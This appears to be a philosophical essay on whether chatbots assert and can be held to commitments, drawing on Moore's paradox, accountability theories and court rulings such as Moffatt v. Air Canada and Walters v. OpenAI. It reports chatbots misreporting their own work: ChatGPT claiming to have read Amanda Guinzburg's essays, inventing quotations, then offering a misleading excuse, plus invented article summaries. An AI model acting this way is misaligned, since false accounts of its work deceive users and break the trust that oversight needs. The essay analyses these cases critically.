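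The models' written reasoning suggests that they reached their answers in another way. In 1,741 samples, 47 per cent mentioned Moore's paradox by name and 48 per cent stated that sincere assertion implies belief. When the sentence came without any context, 70 per cent rejected it directly on the basis of a rule like this. When the context made it acceptable, most found another reading, for example by treating the first half as a report of what was in Robin's notes. None worked out from Robin's evidence and beliefs what she could assert. Written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produces an answer, so Zheng and colleagues treat it only as supporting evidence.

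### Whether the models learned only a fact about sentences

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models seem to know the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers who assert something. Their reading-aloud test counts against the claim that the models know it as a fact about sentences. Such a fact would apply whether Robin read the sentence aloud or asserted it, but the models treated the two cases differently. About half of the written reasoning also uses a rule about speakers, that sincere assertion implies belief. It would be more accurate to say that the models know a rule about asserting and apply it to Robin without first working out what she would say.

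People may do the same. Most of us reject a Moorean sentence at once, without imagining anyone's state of mind. Van Elswyk and Rubio-Fernández do attribute the rejection to mindreading, partly because their participants were more willing to accept "The train arrives at noon, but I think it won't", where the first half can report the timetable instead of the speaker's belief. But the models made a similar allowance for Robin's notes, so this pattern doesn't show whether people are mindreading or applying a well-learned rule. Zheng and colleagues didn't ask people their speaker and listener questions, and human answers might not match perfectly either.

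A more basic limit is that every question was about Robin. A model could identify exactly what assertion requires of Robin without treating any of its own statements as binding.

### A test in the first person

A first-person test would make the model the speaker. Models recognise the well-known Moorean wording, so the test should avoid it and could spread the two halves of the paradox over a conversation. Suppose a user pastes in a museum's leaflet and asks when the museum opens, and the chatbot answers, "It opens at nine." Later she pastes in a newer notice that gives the opening time as ten and asks for a plan for the day, without mentioning the earlier answer. If the chatbot plans for ten, it has taken in the new information. If it also points out that its earlier answer was wrong, it is treating that answer as something it has to correct.

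In a control conversation, the user would ask the chatbot only to read out the line about opening hours. The chatbot would have nothing of its own to correct, though it might mention that the leaflet is out of date. It would be telling if the chatbot withdrew a statement as its own much less often in this conversation than in the other one. Even this wouldn't rule out a trained habit of apologising, so the test would need many topics and some cases where an apology would be out of place.

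Chatbots that deny having beliefs would complicate any such test. Suppose a chatbot trained to disclaim beliefs looks up the weather in Oslo and answers, "It's raining, though as a language model I don't believe anything." This is a Moorean sentence with a reason attached, but a user would probably accept that it's raining and take an umbrella. If the disclaimer is true, then on Moore's explanation either the chatbot isn't asserting that it's raining, and its answer is more like a barometer reading, or it is asserting this and falsely implying that it believes it.

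### When norms of coherence apply

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask when a model can be incoherent at all. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster is arational, because the norms of rationality don't apply to it. They apply only to things that have beliefs, and Hofweber and colleagues argue that not every state that represents the world is a belief. Imagining that I'm the head chef of a French restaurant isn't a mistake just because I'm not one, but believing it would be, because truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs.

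The standard for a base model's internal states is instead how well they help predict text. Even if the model contains a detailed picture of the world, a false picture would serve it better if it predicted the text better. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that base models generally lack beliefs, and that no norm requires them to be coherent. The text they learn from is full of contradictions, so coherence could make them worse at their task. But if developers train a model further for truthfulness, its states may acquire truth as a standard and become beliefs. Connecting the model to a camera, or training it on text chosen for being true, might have the same effect. Hofweber and colleagues grant that human feedback may connect a model only to what raters believe is true.

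A system that aims at truth should also be coherent, because two contradictory beliefs can't both be true. A similar argument covers degrees of belief. Suppose a system has a confidence of 0.8 that it's raining and 0.6 that it isn't. We can measure its inaccuracy by squaring each number's distance from the truth (1 for true, 0 for false) and adding the results. If it's raining, the total is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40, and if it isn't, 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Confidences of 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1 as probabilities should, are more accurate in both cases, with totals of 0.32 and 0.72.

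To measure a model's confidence in a statement, Hofweber and colleagues propose asking whether it is the case and comparing the probabilities of the possible replies:

confidence = probability of assent ÷ (probability of assent + probability of dissent).

If "yes" and its equivalents have a probability of 0.6, "no" and its equivalents 0.2, and evasive replies the rest, the model's confidence is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If it then prints "I am certain", it arguably breaks a further norm of coherence, because one should claim certainty only with very high confidence. Researchers can test this relative of Moore's paradox on a model's own states, without involving Robin. But the measure relies on what the model would reply, so it doesn't work for a model that can lie. Incoherent answers are also hard to interpret, because a model trained first on contradictory text and then for truthfulness may be failing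 at the second task or succeeding at the first.

The argument also applies to the belief norm of assertion, which presupposes beliefs. A base model neither breaks this norm by printing a Moorean sentence in the middle of a story nor conforms to it by printing an accurate weather report. The norm applies to a chatbot only if further training made truth the standard for its states.

Commitment accounts, which Shapiro describes as defining commitment by the norms of a social practice, don't have to start from the system's inner states. Woods treats commitments as social facts about what people ought to do given what they have done, and considers a version on which speakers needn't intend to take on a commitment, as long as others can fairly interpret them as intending to. On that version, a chatbot's statements might bind it even if it has no beliefs. But Woods also holds that asserting something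 commits the speaker to believing it, so a chatbot without beliefs would have a commitment to its listeners that it could never meet. Woods allows for such commitments, as when someone promises the impossible. Still, there would be little point in holding a chatbot to a belief it can't have when its users could instead ask it to give its evidence or take the statement back.

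## A chatbot caught in a false claim

When a chatbot's statement turns out to be wrong, users often ask it to take the statement back. In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a long conversation in which this happened. She had asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to mention in a letter to a literary agent. Stone and Stojnić use the conversation to argue that a chatbot's sentences must have content, since otherwise we couldn't call them false. We can also ask what, if anything, those sentences committed ChatGPT to.

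### From the offer to the admission

ChatGPT offered to pick out the strongest essays once Guinzburg had sent them. When she asked how it would know, it replied, "I'll know by reading them, the same way an editor or agent would". A human assistant who wrote this would be making something close to a promise, a commitment to read each essay and base the advice on its contents. Guinzburg would be entitled to take the advice as the opinion of someone who had read the essays.

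A person who intends to do something also stops considering some of the alternatives. An honest assistant who has decided to read the essays no longer considers praising them unread. Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have such intentions, because training tunes them to produce whatever reply scores best at each point in the dialogue. The offer did remain in the text that ChatGPT was continuing, but the later replies fitted it only by sounding as if ChatGPT had read the essays.

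Guinzburg then sent a link to an essay on Medium. ChatGPT called it "a stunning piece" and praised its restraint, although, according to Stone and Stojnić, it had not retrieved the text. People who make judgements of taste normally imply that they have tried the thing, so "The soup is delicious, but I've never tasted it" is almost as odd as a Moorean sentence. A human assistant who praised the essay would likewise be committed to the claims that it is good and that they had read it, and would have no right to praise it without having read it.

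After more vague praise, Guinzburg asked whether ChatGPT was really reading the essays, since it hadn't mentioned Madonna or Instagram. In Brandom's terms, she was asking it to show that it was entitled to its praise. A good answer would have been a detail that only a reader could know. ChatGPT replied that it was reading "every word", and that a line about Madonna and a description of Instagram as "a collective adolescent breakdown" had stuck with it. Guinzburg had supplied both topics herself and ChatGPT had made up the rest, though its reply looked like the right sort of answer. She pointed out that the lines weren't in the piece. A human assistant would then have lost entitlement to both the quotations and the earlier praise, because the quotations were the only evidence that the assistant had read anything.

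ChatGPT later wrote that Guinzburg was right to be frustrated and that it owed her "a full, honest response". It said it couldn't get the text of an essay on Substack, another publishing site, and hadn't mentioned Madonna or Instagram "because I never saw them". But it also said it could usually read posts on Medium, which implied that it had read hers. Stone and Stojnić report that it hadn't read her Medium posts either.

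When people apologize for a false statement, they withdraw it and usually explain how it came about, so that the listener knows what else to doubt. They also commit to doing better, and the apology restores some trust if the listener accepts it. ChatGPT's admission withdrew, at least by implication, the claim to have read every word. But it wrongly blamed one website, which gave Guinzburg a reason to keep believing the equally baseless praise for her Medium essay.

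An excuse for a false claim can itself be a false claim. In The Scholarly Kitchen (2023), a blog about academic publishing, a writer described asking ChatGPT for evidence that tweets increase a paper's citations. It said a study had found an increase of 9 per cent, then admitted that this was a mistake and apologised. The writer said that a person who called this a mistake would be telling a bald-faced lie, but thought that accusing software of lying was a different matter.

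Guinzburg's challenge didn't give ChatGPT any new access to her essays, so it could hardly do better next time. In *When The Oracle Lies*, another writer complained that ChatGPT's comments on an essay were invented, and ChatGPT responded by inventing more, including a brother the writer never had. Willison had already described a similar case in May 2024, in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article*. Patel, an editor at The Verge, had pasted in the address of an article and asked for a summary. The Verge blocked ChatGPT from opening its pages, and ChatGPT made up a summary instead of reporting that it couldn't open the article.

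A chatbot that could open every link could more easily do what ChatGPT offered to do. But that wouldn't settle whether the offer committed ChatGPT to anything or only led Guinzburg to expect something.

### Having something to lose

Besides a descriptive function, Butlin and Viebahn require that others be able to sanction the speaker. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain that, for Butlin and Viebahn, a speaker is open to sanction only if three things are true:

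- others keep track of the speaker's credibility;
- the speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do;
- losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

People keep track of how reliable chatbots are. Butlin and Viebahn accept that some chatbots may be sensitive to this, since developers use people's judgements of chatbots' answers to shape how they respond. But both deny that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot.

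To show why this matters, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its credibility and it responds, yet it seems wrong to call its readings assertions or pressing the button a punishment. They think the thermometer lacks interests. A system would probably need to be conscious or care about something in itself or its surroundings to have interests, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition.

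Many chatbots have such a button. Users can mark an answer as bad, and the developer may use their marks in training. Complaints made elsewhere can also have an effect. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after users flooded social media with examples of its flattery. The complaints were bad for OpenAI because it had customers to lose, but it is much less clear that they were bad for ChatGPT.

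The requirement may seem too strict even for people, since a man with an hour to live and no family or friends can still tell a lie, although a ruined reputation won't harm him. Butlin and Viebahn can answer that they require only the capacity to suffer a sanction, which he has had all his life. That answer is reasonable, but it means that a speaker needn't have anything at stake in a particular assertion. This makes it harder to explain the requirement by saying that the risk of losing credibility keeps each assertion honest. The requirement has to be about what sort of thing can take part in the practice.

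### What a listener can do with the answer

In *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, Schlangen (2025) develops his earlier account of taking part in norms by asking what an assertion gives the listener. If you tell me that the library is shut and I repeat it, anyone who doubts me can take the matter up with you. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls this passing the buck, and it works because you have to answer for what you told me. If you had no good reason to say it, you might annoy someone, lose status or even go to prison. In Schlangen's view, a commitment exists only if breaking it can have consequences.

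Schlangen calls what chatbots do assertion′. An assertion′ can change what listeners believe, but it doesn't give them the right to that belief, which comes from a speaker's commitment. Suppose Guinzburg had told her agent that a careful reader preferred the Medium essay. If the reader was a person, the agent could phone and ask why. If the reader was ChatGPT, the agent could ask in a new conversation, but might get a completely different opinion with no sign that ChatGPT had ever given another one.

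Schlangen argues that more accurate chatbots wouldn't solve this problem, because accuracy helps mainly with trivia and still leaves only a probability that the answer is right. But people are entitled to believe a good thermometer, which has no commitments, and they can be entitled to believe a chatbot for the same reason if they know its record on similar questions. Schlangen's argument supports a narrower conclusion, that listeners have to vouch for the chatbot's reliability themselves. His suggestion that we trust a chatbot only as much as a conversation in a dream is therefore too severe. He more helpfully notes that a wrong answer does less harm when it will soon be tested. A programmer can run a chatbot's code at once, whereas Guinzburg might have waited months for the agent's reply.

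Schlangen traces the difference to personhood. A person is a single individual with reasons to look after itself, so others can penalize it. He argues that language models don't assert, because assertion requires personhood and they lack it. He also sets out the reverse argument, that language models do assert and so must be persons. Both arguments assume that assertion requires personhood, so we need some other reason to choose between them.

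### Whether users owe a chatbot respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also connects assertion with moral standing, but starts from cooperation. Paul Grice held that people normally fit what they say to the purpose of the conversation by trying to be informative, well grounded, relevant and clear. Almotahari thinks this requires an attitude called discursive respect. Speakers with this attitude give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation when deciding what to say, and act accordingly.

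This kind of respect changes what a person does, as when a boxer who respects an opponent's left hook fights differently because of it. Admiration need not have that effect, since I may admire a stamp collector's knowledge without acting any differently. Guinzburg wanted to know which essays would impress an agent. An assistant who respected that aim would have told her immediately that the links didn't open, even if she would have preferred praise.

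Almotahari's argument can be put in six steps:

1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models can't have it.
3. So they can't be cooperative speakers.
4. To make assertions, one must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that people do when an assertion fully succeeds.
5. Passing on knowledge in that way requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So present-day language models can't make assertions.

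Almotahari supports step 2 by appealing to fairness. When a joint project depends on cooperation, anyone who benefits from a partner's respect without returning it is "mooching", which is unfair. So if chatbots had discursive respect for their users, the users would owe them respect in return. Almotahari holds that users don't owe chatbots this respect, and concludes that chatbots don't have discursive respect for their users.

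This argument infers what a chatbot is like from how we should treat it, whereas we usually reason in the other direction. Someone convinced that a chatbot does take her aims into account could reverse the argument and conclude that she owes the chatbot something. Most people are probably surer that they do no wrong by ignoring a chatbot's aims than about how it works. But if they are sure only because they assume it has no aims or attitudes, the argument comes close to assuming its conclusion.

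Almotahari holds that mooching can be unfair even when it doesn't interfere with anybody's goals, so someone might still mooch off a program that gives nothing up. Another possible reply is that chatbots have "quasi-respect", a state that has the same function as respect without being a human attitude. Almotahari answers that an essential part of respect's function is to give whoever has it a claim to respect in return, so a state that gave a chatbot no such claim would not have the same function.

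Even if the argument succeeds, chatbots could still inform people in another way. Almotahari reserves "assertion" for a particular way of passing on knowledge and grants that this is partly a choice of terms. Chatbots might be more like animals that signal, or like reliable clocks, which we can learn the time from even though they don't tell us anything. ChatGPT's remarks about Guinzburg's essays weren't reliable, so they didn't inform people even in the way a clock does.

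### Toddlers and proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne think neither side of this debate is entirely right. We expect an adult who asserts something to give reasons for it, defend it against reasonable challenges, avoid contradicting it a moment later and take it back if it proves unfounded. Chatbots meet all these expectations "to an impressive degree". They also appear to switch between stating, asking, warning and pretending. Researchers already rely on the difference between stating and pretending when they complain that a chatbot invents facts, since they don't complain when it invents a story on request.

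Williams and Bayne compare chatbots with small children. A toddler who is asked what she did today says "zoo!" She seems to be telling her father that she went to the zoo, much as her older brother would. But she may only half understand her words, and may have little idea of what her father knows. Williams and Bayne also think that losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust sense. They see no sharp point at which a child begins to assert, just as there is none at which she begins to walk. In between, they say, children make proto-assertions, which have only some of the features of assertion or have them only partly.

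They treat the objections to chatbot assertion in the same way, as evidence that chatbots have the required features only in part. For example, chatbots may lack full beliefs but have states that resemble them. In 2024 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns in the internal numbers of two Llama models that tracked whether statements were true. Shifting the numbers along these patterns made the models treat false statements as true, or true ones as false.

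Williams and Bayne agree that the thermometer with the button isn't even a proto-asserter. They explain this by the other things it can't do, such as defend or explain its readings or switch from reporting to pretending. They think we would be less sure that it couldn't make proto-assertions if it had these abilities. That is plausible, but Butlin and Viebahn could insist that even a thermometer that could argue about the temperature would have nothing to lose by being wrong.

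The toddler is a better case for Williams and Bayne, because she has little reputation to lose and still seems to tell her father something. Butlin and Viebahn might answer that she has interests, and may well cry if he doesn't believe her about the zoo. She could then be partly open to sanction, whereas a chatbot without interests wouldn't be. Calling both of them proto-asserters doesn't settle this disagreement.

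Another difficulty is that a partial ability doesn't always lead to partial acts. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, doubt that it makes sense to call something a promise or a bet to some degree. A child may only half understand betting, but we still have to decide whether she owes her brother the sweets she bet. Similarly, saying that ChatGPT "proto-asserted" that it had read the essay doesn't settle whether Guinzburg may complain that it broke its word.

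With toddlers, adults get round this by discounting what they hear. A father takes "zoo!" as a hint and asks the nursery. He knows to check because the child talks like someone still learning. ChatGPT's fluent, specific sentences gave Guinzburg the opposite impression. In this respect, a chatbot is harder than a child to treat sensibly as a partial participant, even if each has about as many of the features of assertion.

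The comparison also has to account for children's development. Williams and Bayne write that proto-assertion is to assertion roughly as toddling is to walking, and toddlers go on to walk. Correction helps a child become a full participant, but as far as the conversation shows, Guinzburg's corrections had no such effect on ChatGPT.

Partial participation in assertion can't require growth towards full participation. A woman with advancing dementia may gradually lose the ability to defend what she says or to remember that she took it back. For a while she still makes something like assertions, although she is moving away from full participation. People also honour what she was before, though, and a chatbot has no such past. Williams and Bayne's definition doesn't mention growth, and they deny that chatbots are proto-asserters in precisely the way toddlers are. The comparison with toddlers therefore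 shows that there can be something between asserting and not asserting, but it gives no reason to expect chatbots to become full participants as children do, or to think that correcting them in conversation will help.

### What could keep a commitment

Even if we grant that ChatGPT committed itself to something, there is a further problem. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, points out that speakers owe the truth to particular people. If I tell you that the sun is shining and it isn't, I owe an apology or an excuse to you, not to the public. Löhr imagines a future assistant, Alexa 2.0, that tells a user in Amsterdam that a film starts at eight. When he complains that eight was the time in Hong Kong, it promises to be more careful. That promise can be kept only if whatever made it still exists when he next asks about a film.

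It isn't obvious what would bear the commitment. Schlangen notes that it is easy to confuse a chatbot type with its tokens, as when we say that two people drive the same car and mean the same model. Developers can also copy a chatbot, restore it from a backup, or give it a different persona by changing its instructions. There are at least three candidates.

| Possible bearer | What lasts | What a user's correction changes |
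|---|---|---|
| The trained model | Its internal numbers, until developers alter them | Nothing, unless developers use it in training |
| One conversation | The text so far | The replies that follow |
| The character, such as "ChatGPT" | A name, a manner and a reputation | What people expect of it |

The trained model lasts longest without change, but it runs many conversations at once. It might have been committed to having read Guinzburg's essays while telling another user that it couldn't open links. People contradict themselves too, but we can put both statements to a person and ask which one they stand by. Guinzburg could see only her own conversation, and the model had access only to that conversation when it replied to her.

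A single conversation fits Brandom's scorekeeping better, because it contained the claim, the challenge and the person to whom ChatGPT would have owed an apology. But no one can hold a conversation responsible for anything after the user has left. A conversation can also split, because some chat programs let a user change an earlier message and get a different continuation. ChatGPT can then admit the invention in one version and defend it in the other. If the user asks which of these it stands by, there may be no answer.

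Users take themselves to be talking to the character, and the reputation that Guinzburg's post damaged was ChatGPT's. On Mallory's account, this speaker exists only in a game of make-believe. An imagined speaker can't be punished or make amends for a real mistake. But not all roles are make-believe. A town clerk's commitments pass to the next clerk because the town honours what the last one signed. A chatbot's character could similarly have commitments if its developer made each new version either stand by what earlier versions had told a user or take it back.

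OpenAI's withdrawn update shows how far chatbots were from this in 2025. Before the withdrawal, ChatGPT called the Fortune reporter's ideas for an outline "a game-changer". Replacing the update changed the tone of later answers, but it didn't take back any of the praise users had already received.

### Memory and retraining

Some chatbots keep notes about a user or search earlier conversations. Löhr mentions Replika, a companion app that remembers what its users have talked about. Alexa 2.0 could keep its promise about film times if it had a note that the user lives in Amsterdam. If ChatGPT had a note that Guinzburg once caught it inventing quotations, it might check that it had the text of her next essay before commenting on it. It would then be responding to its loss of credibility with her in particular, not only to what raters in general had preferred.

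Memory of this kind joins one user's conversations into a longer one, so she can hold the system to what it told her last month. Leighton's point that retrieving an earlier statement isn't the same as owning it still applies. Oddly, the user may also be able to delete the notes, so the person owed a commitment could erase the system's memory of it. And the developer can replace the model while keeping the notes. The new model would be like a doctor who takes over a patient's file and finds a wrong diagnosis. The doctor can correct it and apologise for the practice, but didn't make it. With memory, then, the best candidate for bearing a commitment is the notes together with whatever model is reading them, which resembles the clerk's office more than a clerk.

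Retraining, unlike a note, changes the model. But developers combine complaints from many users, and the resulting model needn't contain any record of who complained or why. Schlangen calls this "some semblance of accountability, but only in aggregate". If retraining stops ChatGPT from inventing quotations, later users benefit, but Guinzburg still hasn't received an accurate account of what went wrong with her essays.

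This also affects Butlin and Viebahn's requirement that speakers be sensitive to their credibility. Training a new model to avoid an old one's faults is a bit like no longer breeding from dogs that bite, which makes later dogs gentler without any dog having learned from a scolding. Further training of the same model is more like teaching a particular dog, but the correction usually comes long after the false claim and from someone other than the user who received it.

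Neither memory nor retraining guarantees that losing credibility is bad for the system. Suppose a chatbot with memory had the long-term aim of getting a user to follow good advice about her health. If she stopped believing the chatbot, it would be less likely to achieve that aim. Whether this gives the chatbot an interest depends on what Butlin and Viebahn mean by caring. If acting reliably towards a goal is enough, a thermostat cares about room temperature, and the thermometer with the button may care about its accuracy. If caring requires feeling, a record of what a chatbot does can't show on its own whether it cares. Butlin and Viebahn don't say what it takes to have interests, so their argument is more convincing about the thermometer than about a system with lasting aims.

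Giving a chatbot such an interest might not make it more honest, either. People who fear for their reputations take more care over what they say, but they also cover up their mistakes. When Guinzburg first asked whether ChatGPT was reading her essays, it claimed to have read every word. A person in its place with a reputation to protect might have made the same claim.

Löhr concludes that we must either accept that chatbots don't really speak, and that we have no good words for what they do, or broaden our notion of responsibility so that it applies to them. Löhr prefers to broaden it, because users can hardly make sense of a conversation with a chatbot without treating its answers as commitments. This may work when a chatbot gets the time of a film wrong and the user only wants a correction and more care in future. It would be less useful to someone who had lost money by relying on a false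 answer, because a model, a conversation or a character has no money to repay her.

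## Courts and mathematicians deciding whose claim it is

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt lost several hundred dollars by relying on a chatbot's false answer. Moffatt's grandmother had just died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who "have already travelled" could still claim the lower rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". Moffatt bought full-price flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the refund within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy excluded claims made after travel. The chatbot had linked to a page stating this policy.

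The Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, so it made no difference whether the false information came from a chatbot or a static page.

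To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading representation, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. Rivers accepted all of this, reasoning that customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was more accurate than another. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

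Rivers therefore treated the chatbot's sentence as a statement by the airline that could be untrue. He didn't ask whether the chatbot had also made a claim. Air Canada never told him what kind of program it was, so he decided the case without knowing whether it composed its answers or picked them from a prepared list. The law scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, cautioned that the decision was low-level and analysed the problem rather superficially.

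### A reader who knew better

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint in a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT made up a summary that, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters was "accused of defrauding and embezzling funds from" the foundation. Walters, who had no part in the lawsuit, sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

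She gave three independent reasons, set out in Tedone's *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (2026). First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position couldn't have taken the output as stating actual facts about Walters. Second, Walters hadn't shown OpenAI was at fault. Third, he had no damages to recover. On the first, Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the test in Georgia law is whether people could reasonably understand a statement "as describing actual facts about the plaintiff". ChatGPT had repeatedly warned Riehl that it sometimes gives inaccurate information, and he concluded the summary was false before acting on it.

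Walters had compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says she doesn't know whether a story is true and then tells it anyway. He also argued, as Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* reports, that people expect facts from a research tool, not fiction. The gossip's disclaimer affects how far she vouches for the story, but not its content. Riehl could judge the summary false only because it said something about Walters. So Cason's finding that the output didn't communicate facts was about how a reader could take the words, and it doesn't imply that they had no content.

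The finding also depended on what this reader knew. Tedone expects such findings to become harder to sustain as people come to trust AI more. If so, the same sentence could legally become a statement of fact because readers had changed, even if the program hadn't. Tedone's review, written in July 2026, mentions no appeal. OpenAI had disputed that it published the sentence, and none of Cason's three reasons settles that question.

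### Grok and Google in German courts

In September 2025, the Hamburg regional court (Landgericht, or LG) issued an interim injunction against xAI, whose chatbot Grok posts answers on X (LG Hamburg, 2025). Grok had given a user a list of German institutions that relied heavily on state funding. The entry for Campact, a political campaigning association, read, in translation, "High share from federal funds; politically active". Campact denied receiving any state money. xAI had an opportunity to respond but offered no evidence, so the court treated Grok's claim as untrue for the purposes of the proceedings.

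The Hamburg court held that an average reader would take the post as a statement of fact, even though an AI had written it. Grok describes its own statements as based on facts, so the court thought users would give them special weight. In Georgia, ChatGPT's warnings about itself had the opposite effect. The Hamburg court held xAI responsible for the post because xAI ran the account and, by presenting Grok's statements there, had at least adopted them as its own. Each breach of the order could cost xAI up to 250,000 euros. According to the published copy, it is unknown whether the order is final.

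In May 2026 LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, gave fuller reasons in interim proceedings against Google. Two related publishing companies had complained about the AI overviews above Google's search results. When someone searched for the publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested adding, the overview began with "Yes" and then described subscription traps. It connected the publishers with dubious firms unrelated to them, although none of the pages it linked to made that connection.

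The court held that the overviews were Google's own statements, because they summarised the results in new words and a new arrangement, and added claims that the linked pages didn't contain. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that people remain liable for their statements even if others could disprove them with further research. It added that the overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. The overviews also carried no warning that they might be unreliable, whereas ChatGPT's answers to Riehl did, so the Munich and Georgia rulings conflict less than they seem to.

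| Case | Did the court or tribunal treat the output as a statement of fact? | Who had to answer for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Moffatt, 2024 | Yes, and the customer could reasonably rely on it | Air Canada |
| Walters, 2025 | No, at least for a reader in the journalist's position | Nobody |
| Campact, 2025 | Yes, despite its origin | xAI, as operator of the account |
| Munich publishers, 2026 | Yes for most of the claims; it treated the others as opinions without a true factual basis | Google, as provider of the AI |

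The Munich court interpreted the overviews using a rule from earlier Federal Constitutional Court cases. Under this rule, a statement means what an unbiased and reasonable audience would take it to mean in context, whatever the speaker intended. The court could therefore decide what the overviews meant without identifying anyone who intended that meaning. This doesn't refute Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view that literal meaning requires intentions, because a court has practical reasons to go by the audience's understanding. A false statement harms a company through the people who read it.

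More strangely, the court's reasoning implies that the overviews contained opinions nobody held. The court defined an opinion by the speaker's subjective relation to what they say, and classed some of the claims as opinions. But it also held that these claims came from an algorithm and didn't express anyone's conviction, which was one reason it gave Google's freedom of expression less weight. A judge can use this category, because a claim's wording shows whether it can be proved true or false, but the category doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the system had a view.

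### The father who sends his daughter for flour

Rulings that hold a chatbot's owner responsible for what it says fit what philosophers call proxy assertion, in which one party makes a claim through another. Williams and Bayne trace the use of this idea for machines to a 2013 paper by Philip Nickel. In Nickel's example, a father sends his young daughter to the shop to buy flour. She does the talking, but the request is his and he is responsible for it. Nickel held that responsibility for a machine's speech likewise lies with people or companies, or with nobody.

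The example works because the father wants flour. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel describe a similar case, in which a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and stands behind all of them. But nobody at OpenAI wanted to say that Walters was an embezzler, and Riehl was presumably the first person to read the sentence. Williams and Bayne object that most conversations with a chatbot have no clear principal, the party whose claim the proxy delivers.

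Even Air Canada, an obvious owner of the claim its chatbot made to Moffatt, didn't mean it, because the airline's policy was the opposite. If the daughter asks for sugar by mistake, her father may have to pay for it even though he didn't want it. Similarly, a company can be held responsible for a claim that nobody there meant to make.

The lack of a principal matters most where liability depends on someone's state of mind. As a public figure, Walters had to prove "actual malice", which in American law means that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. It is hard to show that anyone at OpenAI knew a sentence was false when nobody there had seen it. The German courts were deciding whether to prohibit a statement, and the Munich court explained that German law does not require fault for a prohibition. xAI and Google therefore could not avoid one by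 pointing out that no employee had meant the claim.

Williams and Bayne also use a distinction from Butlin and Viebahn. Someone who reads out a script for another person only passes on that person's assertion. A spokesperson who has some freedom in what to say makes their own assertions about what the principal believes, and others can hold the spokesperson to them. A chatbot that composes its answers looks more like the spokesperson, but then it would have to meet the requirements for assertion that the proxy account was supposed to make unnecessary. The Munich court attributed the overviews to Google because they had their own wording and structure and added new claims. These are also reasons to think that the AI was doing more than reading out a script.

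### What the owner may not owe

Löhr accepts the proxy account for simple transactions. If you ask Alexa to order chocolate and Amazon sends socks, Amazon, not Alexa, owes you an apology. But Löhr thinks the account fails for assistants that hold conversations and keep learning after purchase. In one example, a user tells the imaginary Alexa 2.0 to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no fault, and Amazon had warned that the assistant would make mistakes while it learned. Amazon would be responsible if the product were defective, but it is working as advertised.

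If Alexa 2.0 agreed to turn on the oven and then didn't, the user would still expect somebody to explain why. Löhr calls the lack of anyone who owes this explanation a speech act responsibility gap. It differs from the gap philosophers discuss when a self-driving car kills someone, because the whole community can demand that somebody answer for a death, while a broken promise normally wrongs only the person who received it. Löhr infers that making the owner legally responsible doesn't close the gap, since what the owner owes can differ from what the speaker owes the listener.

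*Moffatt* counts against part of this, because Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care as its customer. An owner can therefore have obligations to a particular listener. But Air Canada couldn't give the chatbot's reasons. Its representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline would update it, much as one would correct a web page. An employee who had given Moffatt the same advice could have explained that they had misread the policy.

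The defamation cases don't test Löhr's argument, because those who complained weren't the users the chatbots had answered. Walters objected to what ChatGPT had told Riehl, and Campact to what Grok had told another user. Cason didn't have to decide who, if anyone, owed Riehl the truth about the lawsuit.

### Credit for proofs

Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot's words, but AI companies are keen to publicize their models' proofs. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) describes three approaches to credit. OpenAI signs papers as a company, Anthropic lists Claude as the author, and thousands of mathematicians have signed a declaration that reserves credit for humans.

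The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* appeared in June 2026 with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. It describes authors as people "who take credit for their discovery and assume responsibility for their correctness". Most publishers already refuse to list AI tools as authors. They follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, according to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). The Committee holds that such tools can't take responsibility for a paper and, because they aren't legal entities, can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. This resembles Butlin and Viebahn's condition that others must be able to sanction a speaker, although their condition concerns interests rather than legal status.

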